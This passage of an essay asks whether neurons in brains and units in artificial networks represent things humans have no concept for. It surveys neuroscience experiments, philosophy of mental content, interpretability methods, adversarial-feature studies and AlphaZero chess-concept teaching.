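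But the hypothesis is about facts and what explains them, however people phrase their questions. Someone with a headache can represent the fact that they are in pain. If P explains that fact and they cannot represent P, then they can represent a fact but not its explanation. McGinn expects such cases because he thinks some questions lie on the border between those humans can ask and those they can't, a border that Hofweber's imaginary integers did not have.

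Hofweber allows some exceptions to his hypothesis, so it could be true even if McGinn is right. But each exception makes it harder to use the hypothesis to explain why people never seem to encounter ineffable facts.

Hofweber leaves open whether naming a property is enough to represent it. If it is, the two views would be compatible, because anyone can say that the brain has P and that P explains consciousness. McGinn's argument would then concern what people can understand, not what they can state.

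## Whether everyday concepts describe what brain cells encode

Even if McGinn is right that humans can't explain why brain activity produces experience, scientists can still study what information that activity carries. When a frog sees a fly, certain cells fire and the frog snaps at it, so the cells seem to represent something about the world. It is less clear whether humans have a word for what they represent. If some cells encode things that people have no concept for, researchers could study a real gap in human thought instead of relying on thought experiments about aliens.

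### How a cell gets its label

To find out what a cell in the visual system encodes, researchers usually show an animal pictures, record how strongly the cell fires, and look for what the most effective pictures have in common. If a cell responds strongly to twenty faces and weakly to twenty houses, they call it a face cell.

The researchers' own concepts affect each of these steps. They have to choose which pictures to show, because nobody could show them all. Even a grid of 100 by 100 dots, each black or white, allows 2^10,000 pictures, or about 10^3,010. So researchers often choose pictures of things they already have words for, such as faces and hands. They also have to decide what counts as a response. Many average a cell's firing over a fraction of a second, which hides any change in the firing during that time.

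Finally, someone has to say what the pictures that make a cell respond strongly have in common. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce (2026) describe a cell that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. They suggest that people who look at whole objects may struggle to pick out the small features such pictures share.

Monkeys may also see a picture differently from the people who label it. People often see faces in objects that have none. *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* reports that monkeys' face cells respond to pictures of these objects mainly because of the object parts in them. Monkeys like to look at these pictures, but that doesn't show that they see faces, because they also like to look at small round shapes and can't tell us what they see.

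### The frog's fly detector

In 1959 the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small, dark, moving things. They were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Philosophers have since argued about whether the signal from such a cell means "fly", "food" or "small, dark, moving thing". In a pond where nearly every small, dark, moving thing is an edible fly, all three fit. They differ over when the frog makes a mistake:

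| What the frog snaps at | If the signal means "fly" | If it means "food" | If it means "small, dark, moving thing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fly | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| An edible beetle | Mistake | Correct | Correct |
| A rolling lead pellet | Mistake | Mistake | Correct |

One reply is that biological function determines what the signal means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes several theories of this kind. Fodor objected that if flies and small, dark, moving things always occurred together, snapping at one would be as useful as snapping at the other, so natural selection couldn't favour one description over the other. The usual answer is that the heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only pumping is its function.

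This answer doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped. Things set off the cell by being small, dark and moving, and they kept the frog alive by being nutritious. Karen Neander argues that the signal represents something small, dark and moving, because a frog's eye can't detect nutrition and so can't have been selected for responding to it. Millikan focuses on the systems that use the signal, which help the frog only when it catches food. Nicholas Agar combines the two views and proposes that the signal represents "small, dark, moving food".

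Others think there may be no single right answer. Dennett considers this harmless, and David Papineau thinks it is true of any creature that lacks separate beliefs and desires. Frances Egan, in a comment on The Brains Blog's *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no existing theory gives mental states contents as precise as we usually assume they have. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, agrees that existing theories fail, but offers a new one based on function. *Determinacy of content* argues that we can rule out some descriptions of an animal's thoughts by studying its needs and abilities, though some uncertainty will remain. This seems right for the frog. If it treats flies and beetles alike, we have little reason to describe its thought as "fly", but its behaviour may never show whether we should choose "food" instead.

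A third possibility is that the content is definite but human language can't state it exactly. Beck (2019) argues that animals' thoughts are structured so differently from our sentences that, like the *Mona Lisa*, they can only be approximated in words.

Even if Beck is right that no sentence translates the frog's signal exactly, humans may still be able to represent what the signal is about. A biologist can measure how strongly the cell fires at spots of each size, speed and darkness, and report the results more precisely than any phrase could. The biologist and the frog's cell then represent the same spots in different ways. The three labels also make the frog a poor example of a gap in human concepts, because the difficulty is that too many of our words fit the signal.

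### Pictures evolved for single cells

Researchers can rely less on their own categories if they use a cell's responses to decide which pictures to show next. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, did this in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area that helps to recognise objects. They used an artificial network, trained on more than a million photographs, that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a colour picture. Each experiment went as follows:

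1. The researchers showed a monkey 40 pictures of random grey textures, each for a tenth of a second, and recorded how strongly the cell fired.
2. A program kept the ten lists of numbers behind the most effective pictures. It made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering lists from that round, favouring those that had made the cell fire most.
3. The network turned the lists into pictures for the next round. This continued for up to 250 rounds, over one to three hours.

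The researchers ran 46 experiments on six monkeys, recording from either one cell or a few neighbouring ones. The response to the evolved pictures changed significantly in 45 experiments, almost always by growing stronger. The researchers also compared the strongest response to an evolved picture with the strongest response to a natural one. The two differed significantly in 25 experiments, and the evolved picture produced the stronger response in 24 of them.

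Some of the pictures resembled things people have words for. In three runs, one cell produced a brown shape topped by a smaller, rounder pink or brown area with dark spots. When the researchers tested this cell with 2,550 natural pictures, five of the ten that it responded to most strongly showed a monkey's head and torso. Another site produced something like a person in the mask and gown that the animals' carers wore. But others produced a small black square, or something black with orange below it. Ponce and colleagues write that some patterns "did not map to any clear semantic category".

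They also searched a large collection of labelled photographs for the ones most similar to each evolved picture. For a monkey whose cells responded best to faces, the labels included "macaque", "toy terrier" and "Windsor tie" (photographs of ties often show people). For a monkey whose cells responded best to places, they included "espresso maker", "whiskey jug" and "rock beauty", which is a fish. These last three objects have little in common, but their photographs all contained long contours, so "long contours" is a better label than any of the object names, and it is still ordinary English.

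The method still depends partly on human choices, because the network learned from photographs that people took and sorted. But it can produce pictures that don't resemble any particular object, as *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* points out. An evolved picture also doesn't show everything a cell responds to. Runs on the same cell gave similar but not identical pictures, and the cell might have responded even more strongly to others.

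### Whether face cells represent faces

In *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge pictures evolved to make face cells fire strongly. People rated these pictures only slightly more face-like than pictures evolved for other cells. Natural pictures that people found more face-like also made the face cells fire more, but the evolved pictures made the cells fire strongly despite their low ratings. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that faces have, not to the category of faces.

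The word "face" still helps predict what face cells do. *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* describes recordings from two monkeys looking at complex scenes. Their face cells responded to the place where a body indicated a face should be, even if something else was there. A description of only the features in that part of the scene would not predict this response.

Researchers have had similar doubts about labels for cells in the human brain. The best-known labelled cell fired at pictures of the actor Jennifer Aniston from different viewpoints. Scientists have usually thought that cells in the same regions encode a person's identity, whatever the picture looks like. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human amygdala*, argue instead that the code is based on visual features.

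Cells may look easier to label when researchers study many of them together. Brain scans measure activity in small blocks of tissue, each containing a great many cells. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that when a computer designed pictures to activate blocks in face areas of the human brain, the pictures contained clear eyes and mouths. This is compatible with Bardon and colleagues' result, since cells that each respond to a different part of a face could together respond best to something like a whole face.

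Wang and Ponce evolved two pictures at once for the same site in the brain, using one network that produces textures and another that produces realistic objects. For one site, the first network produced a brown curved surface and the second produced a bird-like creature on grass. Both pictures activated the site about equally strongly, and the curve of the surface also appeared in the bird's neck. Wang and Ponce think shared local features explain their results better than the possibility that the site responds to two unrelated things. When they compared which parts of each picture mattered most to the response, the median correlation was 0.13 for pictures evolved for the same site and almost zero for pictures evolved for different sites. This supports their explanation, but 0.13 is low enough that other explanations remain possible.

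They also found that the responses changed over time. In the inferotemporal cortex, textures had the stronger effect from 50 to 90 milliseconds after a picture appeared, but objects did from 110 milliseconds onward. A single label for a cell might therefore be wrong even if it correctly describes its average response.

### Describing cells in sentences

A longer description may capture what a cell encodes when no single word does. Lad, Franke and colleagues tested this in *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) for 438 cells in V1, the first area of the cortex to process vision, and 205 in V4, a later area. They trained an artificial network, or "digital twin", to predict each cell's responses, and used it to find the 15 photographs out of 1.2 million that should activate the cell most. A language model summarised detailed captions of these photographs as a short description of what the cell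 responds to. Another program drew new pictures from the description, and the digital twin predicted the cell's response to them.

After the researchers adjusted the position, size and angle of the new pictures, the best one reached the top 5% of responses to natural photographs for 96.1% of the V4 cells. Random photographs with the same adjustments did so for only 8.8%. The descriptions worked equally well for V1. But descriptions of what makes cells fire less than usual worked less well there, reaching the bottom 5% for only 56.6% of the cells tested, compared with 97.6% in V4.

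This is strong evidence that ordinary words capture much of what these cells respond to. It doesn't conflict with the finding about face cells, because the captions described colours, textures and positions in detail instead of relying on object names. But the test is fairly easy to pass, since the top 5% of 1.2 million photographs is 60,000. For instance, one description correctly mentioned an eye-like shape, but the pictures drawn from it didn't fully reflect that the cell responds regardless of background colour. Lad and colleagues also tested the new pictures only on the digital twins, not on the monkeys.

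### Replacing everyday concepts of the mind

The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland think neuroscience may replace the everyday concepts we use for the mind, such as belief and desire. In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* (1981), Paul Churchland argues that these concepts belong to a theory, which he calls folk psychology. One of its laws is that anyone who fears that something is true wants it not to be true. Like any theory, folk psychology could be false. He points out that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory or mental illness, has hardly improved since the ancient Greeks, and doesn't fit with the rest of science. He expects scientists to abandon it, as they abandoned alchemy.

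Churchland imagines three ways this might happen. Scientists might discover that a brain state is best described as a solid shape in four or five dimensions, and that a sentence is only a one-dimensional projection of it. The sentence would carry some information about the state but lose most of it, just as a ball and a coin can cast the same round shadow. Scientists might also invent a language with a grammar unlike any human one, whose strings of symbols are neither true nor false. Or people might link their brains directly. He estimates that the two halves of a brain exchange at least 200 million bits a second, 400,000 times the 500 bits a second he allows for spoken English.

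Critics say the view refutes itself. If there are no beliefs, the statement that there are none doesn't express a belief, and so means nothing. Churchland answers that this assumes a theory of meaning based on folk psychology. He compares the critics to someone in the seventeenth century arguing that anyone who denies that vital spirit exists must lack it, and so must be dead, a comparison he credits to Patricia Churchland. This is a good answer, but it shows only that the view could be true. Folk psychology is still very good at predicting that someone who promised to meet us at noon will turn up, and it may never have been meant to explain sleep. The experiments on visual cells don't decide the matter either, because a person can believe that they see a face even if no cell in their brain responds only to faces.

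Even if the Churchlands are right, the new concepts would still be formed by humans. Churchland says that his invented language "proves to be learnable" and that everyone on Earth uses it within two generations. His argument therefore concerns the limits of the concepts people have now, not the concepts they could form. His linked brains are a less clear case, since people with implants might count as having a different kind of mind.

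### Missing words and missing concepts

One of Ponce and colleagues' sites produced an image with a tan area, two large black dots side by side, and a light area below. English has no single word for this pattern, but ordinary words can describe it.

A person can also lack a concept and then acquire it. Scientists describe many V1 cells with Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from a centre. Along one direction, such a function can have the form

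g(x) = e^(−x²/2σ²) × cos(2πfx)

where f sets how close together the stripes are and σ sets how far they extend before fading. Someone who knows only the words "edge" and "stripe" doesn't have this concept, but can learn it. V1 is also where Lad and colleagues' descriptions worked least well, so a failure to describe a cell in sentences need not mean that humans can't form the right concept.

Most of these experiments show only that people lack a convenient word for what a cell encodes, and none shows that a cell encodes something humans could never form a concept of.

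The digital twins are artificial networks that predict cells' responses more accurately than any simple formula, but nobody can tell from their many numbers what a cell responds to. If such a network counts as a true description, then people can represent what the cell encodes without grasping it intuitively. To understand the description, they would have to work out what the network's parts represent, which raises the same problem of labels.

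## Whether neural networks represent things humans have no concept for

Researchers can read every number inside an artificial neural network, change any of them and run the network again on the same input. They can't do this with a brain, so networks are a better place to look for representations that match no human concept. But researchers still have to work out what each part of a network represents, and most methods for doing this rely on concepts people already have.

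### How a network comes to have features

An artificial neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function, which often turns negative totals into zero. Suppose a neuron receives a three-by-three patch of pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black. Its weights are 1 for each pixel in the left column, 0 for the middle and −1 for the right. If only the left column is white, the total is 3. If the whole patch is white, the total is 3 − 3 = 0. The neuron therefore responds to a vertical edge that is brighter on the left. Neurons in later layers can combine edges into shapes, and shapes into objects such as wheels.

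These weights start out random, and a training program, rather than a person, changes them to reduce the network's errors. For example, a network with a single weight of 0.5 turns an input of 2 into 1. If the correct output is 3, that is too low by 2. A weight of 0.6 would produce 1.2, which is too low by only 1.8, so the program raises the weight a little. In a real network, the program adjusts millions or billions of weights at once, over many examples.

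A feature is a pattern that a network has learned to detect and use. Training favours any feature that reduces errors, whether or not people have a concept for it. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) gives the example of a network that has to tell sweaters from shoes. The network could use cues that people also notice, such as overall shape or shoelaces. It could also use a fine texture that is typical of sweaters but that people ignore, or something peculiar to the training photographs, such as the background.

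### Methods that start from labelled examples

The simplest way to look for a concept in a network is a probe. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains it with a network of three neurons, whose average activities on text about cats are 0.8, 0 and 0.35. These numbers define a direction. To score how far the network's activity on new text points that way, researchers can multiply each neuron's activity by the matching number and add the results. Activities of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.4 score 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70, which suggests cats. Activities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0 score only 0.08.

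A network can contain information that it never uses, so a successful probe doesn't show that the network relies on the concept. In 2018 Been Kim and colleagues introduced concept activation vectors, which help to test this:

1. Researchers collect pictures that show a concept, such as stripes, and pictures that don't.
2. They run both sets through the network and record the activity of one layer.
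3. They find the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activity. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to it.
4. They shift the layer's activity slightly in this direction and see whether the network's answer changes, for example towards "zebra".

Kim and colleagues found that one network relied on the colour red to recognise fire engines, and that another associated aprons with women.

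This method can't find a concept that people lack because, as Freiesleben points out, researchers would first have to supply examples of it. The method can also mislead researchers about familiar concepts. If the only orange things in the pictures are basketballs, the vector for "basketball" may be a vector for "orange".

A method called network dissection has a similar limit. Researchers start with pictures in which people have marked regions such as "airplane" or "grass", then find the label whose regions best match those that activate each neuron. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) compares this with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's argument that the best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. Similarly, a neuron that matches "airplane" might respond to any shiny tube with horizontal bars.

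The matches are also weaker than they sound. The score is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover, and a score of 0.04 is enough for a match. Two regions of 100 pixels each would pass if they shared only eight, since 8/192 is just over 0.04. Freiesleben reports that even in the network with the most matches, only a small fraction of units passed, and about three-quarters of the concepts on the list matched no unit. The other units might represent familiar things that weren't on the list, or represent something only in combination with other units, so the lack of a match doesn't show that they represent things people have no concept for.

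### Methods that start from the network

Researchers can instead let the network's activity determine what they look at. In feature visualisation, a program gradually alters a picture to make a chosen neuron fire as strongly as possible, much as Ponce and colleagues did with monkeys' neurons.

Sparse autoencoders look for features spread over several neurons. Anthropic (2023) argued that single neurons were not a natural unit for people to understand. If neurons 1 and 2 firing together means "cat", and neurons 1 and 3 firing together means "chair", then people can't learn much from neuron 1 alone. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild the first network's activity accurately while adding together only a few directions at a time from a large collection. Each direction is a candidate feature, and nobody has to list any concepts beforehand.

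These collections haven't been as reliable as researchers first hoped. According to Astral Codex Ten, teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. So a puzzling feature might come from the autoencoder rather than the network it describes.

Human concepts also come in at the last step, when a person or a language model describes a feature based on what activates it. Freiesleben notes that people who expect to find familiar concepts in ambiguous pictures are likely to find them. Some newer methods depend on words even more directly. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a technique that reveals which concepts a language model could soon put into words. They find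 that these representations rest on a much larger amount of automatic processing. The technique is useful for checking what a model is reasoning about, but it is more likely to miss anything that has no word. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes Chris Olah, who helped found this field, as suggesting that much of what networks contain may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

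### Patterns that people cannot see

The best-known evidence that neural networks use features people don't comes from their mistakes. Researchers added faint noise to a photograph of a panda, and a network classified it as a gibbon, although people saw no difference between the original and altered images. The error at first looked like a malfunction.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues tested another explanation. They started with small photographs in ten categories, such as cats and dogs. They altered each one slightly so that a network classified it as another category, chosen at random, and labelled it with that category. A picture that everyone would call a dog might therefore be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

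The new network got 63% of them right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a network trained on the original pictures. To a person, its training set looked randomly mislabelled. Only the tiny alterations connected the pictures with their labels, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats and help to identify them. In another version, every picture of a given category received the same wrong label, so a network that relied on the visible shapes would get real photographs wrong. The network trained on this version still got 44% right. Ilyas and colleagues call such patterns non-robust features, because they predict the right answer in ordinary photographs but a tiny change can reverse them.

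The philosopher Cameron Buckner asked in 2020 whether these patterns are real properties that scientists could investigate, or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. Even an artefact can be informative. A siren sounds higher as it approaches because of how the siren and the listener are moving, not because the siren itself changes. Astronomers use the same effect in light to measure how fast galaxies are receding. A non-robust feature could likewise be an artefact and still tell us something about cats, once someone worked out how it arises.

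Altered pictures that fool one network often fool others, so the patterns that cause these errors can't all be quirks of a single network. But different networks often have similar designs and learn from similar photographs, so they could share artefacts.

Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. He cites the success of concept activation vectors as evidence of human concepts and Ilyas and colleagues' results as evidence of non-human ones. He also argues that both kinds include reliable concepts, because engineers can reuse part of a network trained for one task in another. He speculates that the useful concepts people don't use far outnumber the ones they do.

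His conclusion is weaker evidence of limits on human thought than it may seem. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, so "smartphone" was not a human concept a hundred years ago. Non-human concepts therefore include any that people haven't formed yet. Being unable to see a pattern is also only perceptual closure. People can't see infrared, but they have a concept of it. Similarly, if researchers found that a non-robust feature was a certain arrangement of very fine stripes, they would have a concept of it even though they still couldn't see it in a photograph.

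### Networks in science

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people who questioned him. Engineers use his name for a network that succeeds by relying on an accidental pattern in its data, such as recognising wolves by the snow behind them. *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem* (Boge 2024) describes the opposite problem, in which a network trained on a large and poorly understood dataset might succeed because it tracks a real and general feature that no human has a concept for.

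Boge is reluctant to say that such a network has concepts. He thinks concepts must at least combine with one another and be usable when the thing they represent isn't present. For example, a dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat can combine its representation of that dog with either role. Boge suggests that networks instead have "functional concept proxies", parts that function much like concepts but fail in ways that real concepts would not. On this view, a network could detect something new but be unable to communicate it.

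One of Boge's examples is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shape of a protein from the sequence of its building blocks. In a 2020 competition it outperformed about 100 other methods, and for two-thirds of the test proteins its predictions were as accurate as laboratory measurements. Boge also quotes a staff member at the protein-folding game Foldit, who wrote in January 2020 that the first AlphaFold had improved predictions without directly increasing people's understanding of how sequence relates to structure.

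AlphaFold2's success is good evidence that a system can predict things people don't yet understand, but weaker evidence that people lack a concept it uses. Its designers built in information about evolution, geometry and physical forces, and it may combine thousands of small, familiar clues of these kinds. Nobody could follow such a calculation in their head, but that would be a limit of memory. To show that AlphaFold2 tracks something people have no concept for, researchers would have to find the feature inside it that does so.

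### Whether networks converge

Some researchers expect the differences between networks to shrink as networks improve. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. One of their reasons is that there are fewer ways to do many tasks well than to do one, so more capable networks should be more alike.

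Huh and colleagues compared vision networks with language models using captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the other pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. For its caption, they found the other captions that a language model represented most similarly. They measured how much the two lists overlapped. Better language models matched vision networks more closely, but the score reached only about 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. They leave open whether this is strong agreement with some noise or weak agreement with large differences still to explain.

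Later work gives more support to the second reading. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity partly because of their size. After they corrected for this, networks still tended to place the same things close together, but most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that this local match becomes much weaker when the neighbours come from millions of items instead of about a thousand. The nearest neighbours of a picture of a poodle in a small collection may be whatever other dogs are there, but in a large collection two networks match only if they make much finer distinctions in the same way, which apparently they often fail to do.

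Even complete convergence between networks wouldn't show that they have only human concepts, because they might all converge on something useful that people lack. Or they might converge on human concepts because they learn from photographs people chose to take and text people wrote. In that case, we could infer little from their convergence about what else there is to represent.

Comparing networks with people is a more direct test. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2025), Du and colleagues had language models choose the odd one out from sets of three objects. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects and looked for a small number of dimensions that would explain them. If a model keeps grouping a cat with a horse and excluding a hammer, one dimension may be something like "animal". People could interpret the resulting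 66 dimensions, which grouped objects much as human choices do.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2025), Mahner and colleagues applied a similar method to a network trained to classify pictures and found larger differences. People's choices depended mostly on what kind of thing an object was, whereas the network's depended much more on visual properties such as colour and texture. The network's dimensions looked easy to interpret, but comparing them directly with the human ones showed substantial differences.

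Both studies used objects that people have words for. The studies can show whether a model sorts familiar objects as people do, but they are unlikely to reveal a feature of anything outside that set.

### The cat and car neuron

For years, the best-known example of an unintelligible neuron was one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that fired at both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it seems to respond to several unrelated things. Their main explanation, called superposition, was that a network with more features than neurons packs unrelated features into the same neuron because they rarely occur together.

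In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata argued that researchers, including himself, had misread this evidence. He looked at the pictures again for a single thing the neuron might be detecting and found a V shape. The neuron also fires at the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and round shapes inhibit it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he later clarified that the neuron does detect cats and cars, which have the V shape in common.

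Cammarata thinks many odd combinations arise because a neuron comes to respond to related things as the network learns. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another mostly fired at words beginning with "pr", but also at some strings of code and some Bengali text. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes him as saying that the code also contained "pr" words once he decoded it, and that he found much the same when he translated the Bengali.

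He also applied this approach to the language model Qwen3-32B. He treated each neuron's positive and negative activity as two separate "poles" and estimated that about 90% of poles have one main function and another 7% have two related ones. The other 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, he could interpret only 1.7% of neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. thezvi warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, but the new GPT-2 XL result suggests that much of what looked unintelligible looked that way because the tools were inadequate.

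In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, November 2026), Shone and Dunlap reached a similar conclusion by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron fires at a question about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and at a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have no obvious connection, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to answer "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

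Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how well descriptions in ordinary language predict what neurons do. Given only a neuron's description, a language model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. That test is fairly easy, since the description "legal documents" would be enough to pick out most passages that activate a neuron for one particular kind of contract. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activity with values predicted from the description. This restored 73% of the performance that such a replacement could restore. They also say that some neurons really are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

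Other researchers dispute how much this changes. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also worries that a neuron for pointed objects could do something quite different when it fires with another neuron. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports.

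Even if every neuron in a language model had a clear label, some of what the model represents might remain unlabelled, because features might also exist outside the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described about as concisely with neurons as with the features from sparse autoencoders. But in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects superposition in the residual stream, the numbers through which the model's layers pass information to one another.

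These results make it less likely that networks are full of features people could never describe, but they don't rule out some. A network with a million neurons has two million poles, so if 2–4% were not understood, that would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. A neuron that detected something people have no concept for might not be among them, because someone might have given it the nearest familiar label.

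### Noise, mixtures and missing concepts

When nobody can say what a feature represents, it might be noise, meaning an accident of training that corresponds to nothing general. It might be a complicated mixture of familiar concepts. Or it might be a simple concept that people lack. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| Test | Noise | Mixture of familiar concepts | Simple concept people lack |
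|---|---|---|---|
| Train the network again from other random weights and on new data | The feature rarely reappears | It may reappear | It usually reappears |
| Remove the feature | Predictions on new data hardly get worse | They get worse | They get worse, probably on many tasks |
| Predict its activity from a description in existing words | No description works | A detailed enough description works | Descriptions keep failing on new examples |

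The second test can mislead because a network may have several units that represent the same concept. Freiesleben describes a network in which as many as 37 units matched "airplane". Removing units that match a concept reduced performance on the relevant category by only about 8% on average. He takes this as evidence that the units don't represent the concept, but it could also mean that other units compensated for the loss. Researchers would have to remove all the units that might represent the concept at once to find out.

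Ilyas and colleagues' non-robust features helped a new network classify real photographs, so they are not noise. Nobody has shown whether these features are simple concepts or mixtures. Familiar concepts are enough to describe what one of Cammarata's neurons responds to, a sense of righteousness when a cheap purchase works better than the expensive alternative, though there may be no word for this in any language.

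The hardest distinction is between a mixture and a simple concept that people lack, because what counts as simple depends on the concepts someone already has. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" for the reverse. "Grue" seems like a mixture to us, but someone who started with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green". So a feature that takes a long description in English may still be simple for the network.

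Looking at how the network computes and uses a feature would help show whether it is a new concept or a mixture of familiar ones. If the feature merely adds up the outputs of earlier neurons that detect fur, whiskers and pointed ears, it is a mixture. It is more like a new concept if many later parts of the network rely on it and it improves predictions about things that were not in the training data. Even then, the difference may be one of degree. Density combines weight and volume, but children who learn about it still gain a new concept.

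A feature that passed all the tests for a simple missing concept would show that current human concepts leave something out. It would be evidence of cognitive closure only if people still couldn't form the concept after seeing many examples, experimenting with the network and inventing a word for what the feature detects.

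## Whether people can learn a machine's concepts

If a machine has a concept that people lack, researchers can try to teach it to them. This is a practical version of Hofweber's incommunicability test, with a machine in place of the alien. The machine often can't explain the concept in English, so people may have to learn it from examples of what the machine does.

### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

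Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person. It combines a neural network, which evaluates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations of the game. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find concepts in the program that people didn't have, and to teach them to some of the world's best players.

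They treated a concept as a unit of knowledge that corresponds to a direction in the activity of one network layer. To find one, they compared the continuation AlphaZero rated best in a position with continuations it rated worse. They looked for a direction that relied on few neurons and gave the better continuation a higher score at every step. Suppose that at one step, three neurons have activities of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the better continuation and 0.4, 0.2 and 0.6 in the worse one. A direction that counts only the first neuron scores them 0.9 and 0.4, so it correctly ranks the better continuation higher. The real layers had up to 16,384 neurons, and each direction had to do this for many comparisons.

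Many of the directions found this way stood for familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. They first checked whether another network could learn each concept. For each direction, they collected other positions in which it separated the better continuation from the worse one. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. For the concepts they report, this version learned faster than one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the 20% limit, so the discarded concepts may have been teachable.

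The other filter was for novelty. They kept a direction only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than from its activity on grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so only 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates would have passed both filters. A concept that passes this filter is less typical of human games, but grandmasters might know it and rarely get to use it.

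Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They tried one set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Each player worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

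| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked Black to attack it with a pawn, and only then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour takes an extra move, but it draws the pawn forward and weakens the shelter around Black's king. This later lets White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and come out ahead. The grandmaster's score on the concept behind this puzzle rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

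It is less clear what the players learned. Schut and colleagues compared their student network with one trained on random positions, but had no such comparison for the grandmasters. Studying AlphaZero's solutions may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this, though they think players this experienced already look for such moves. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, and four players are too few to settle the question. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

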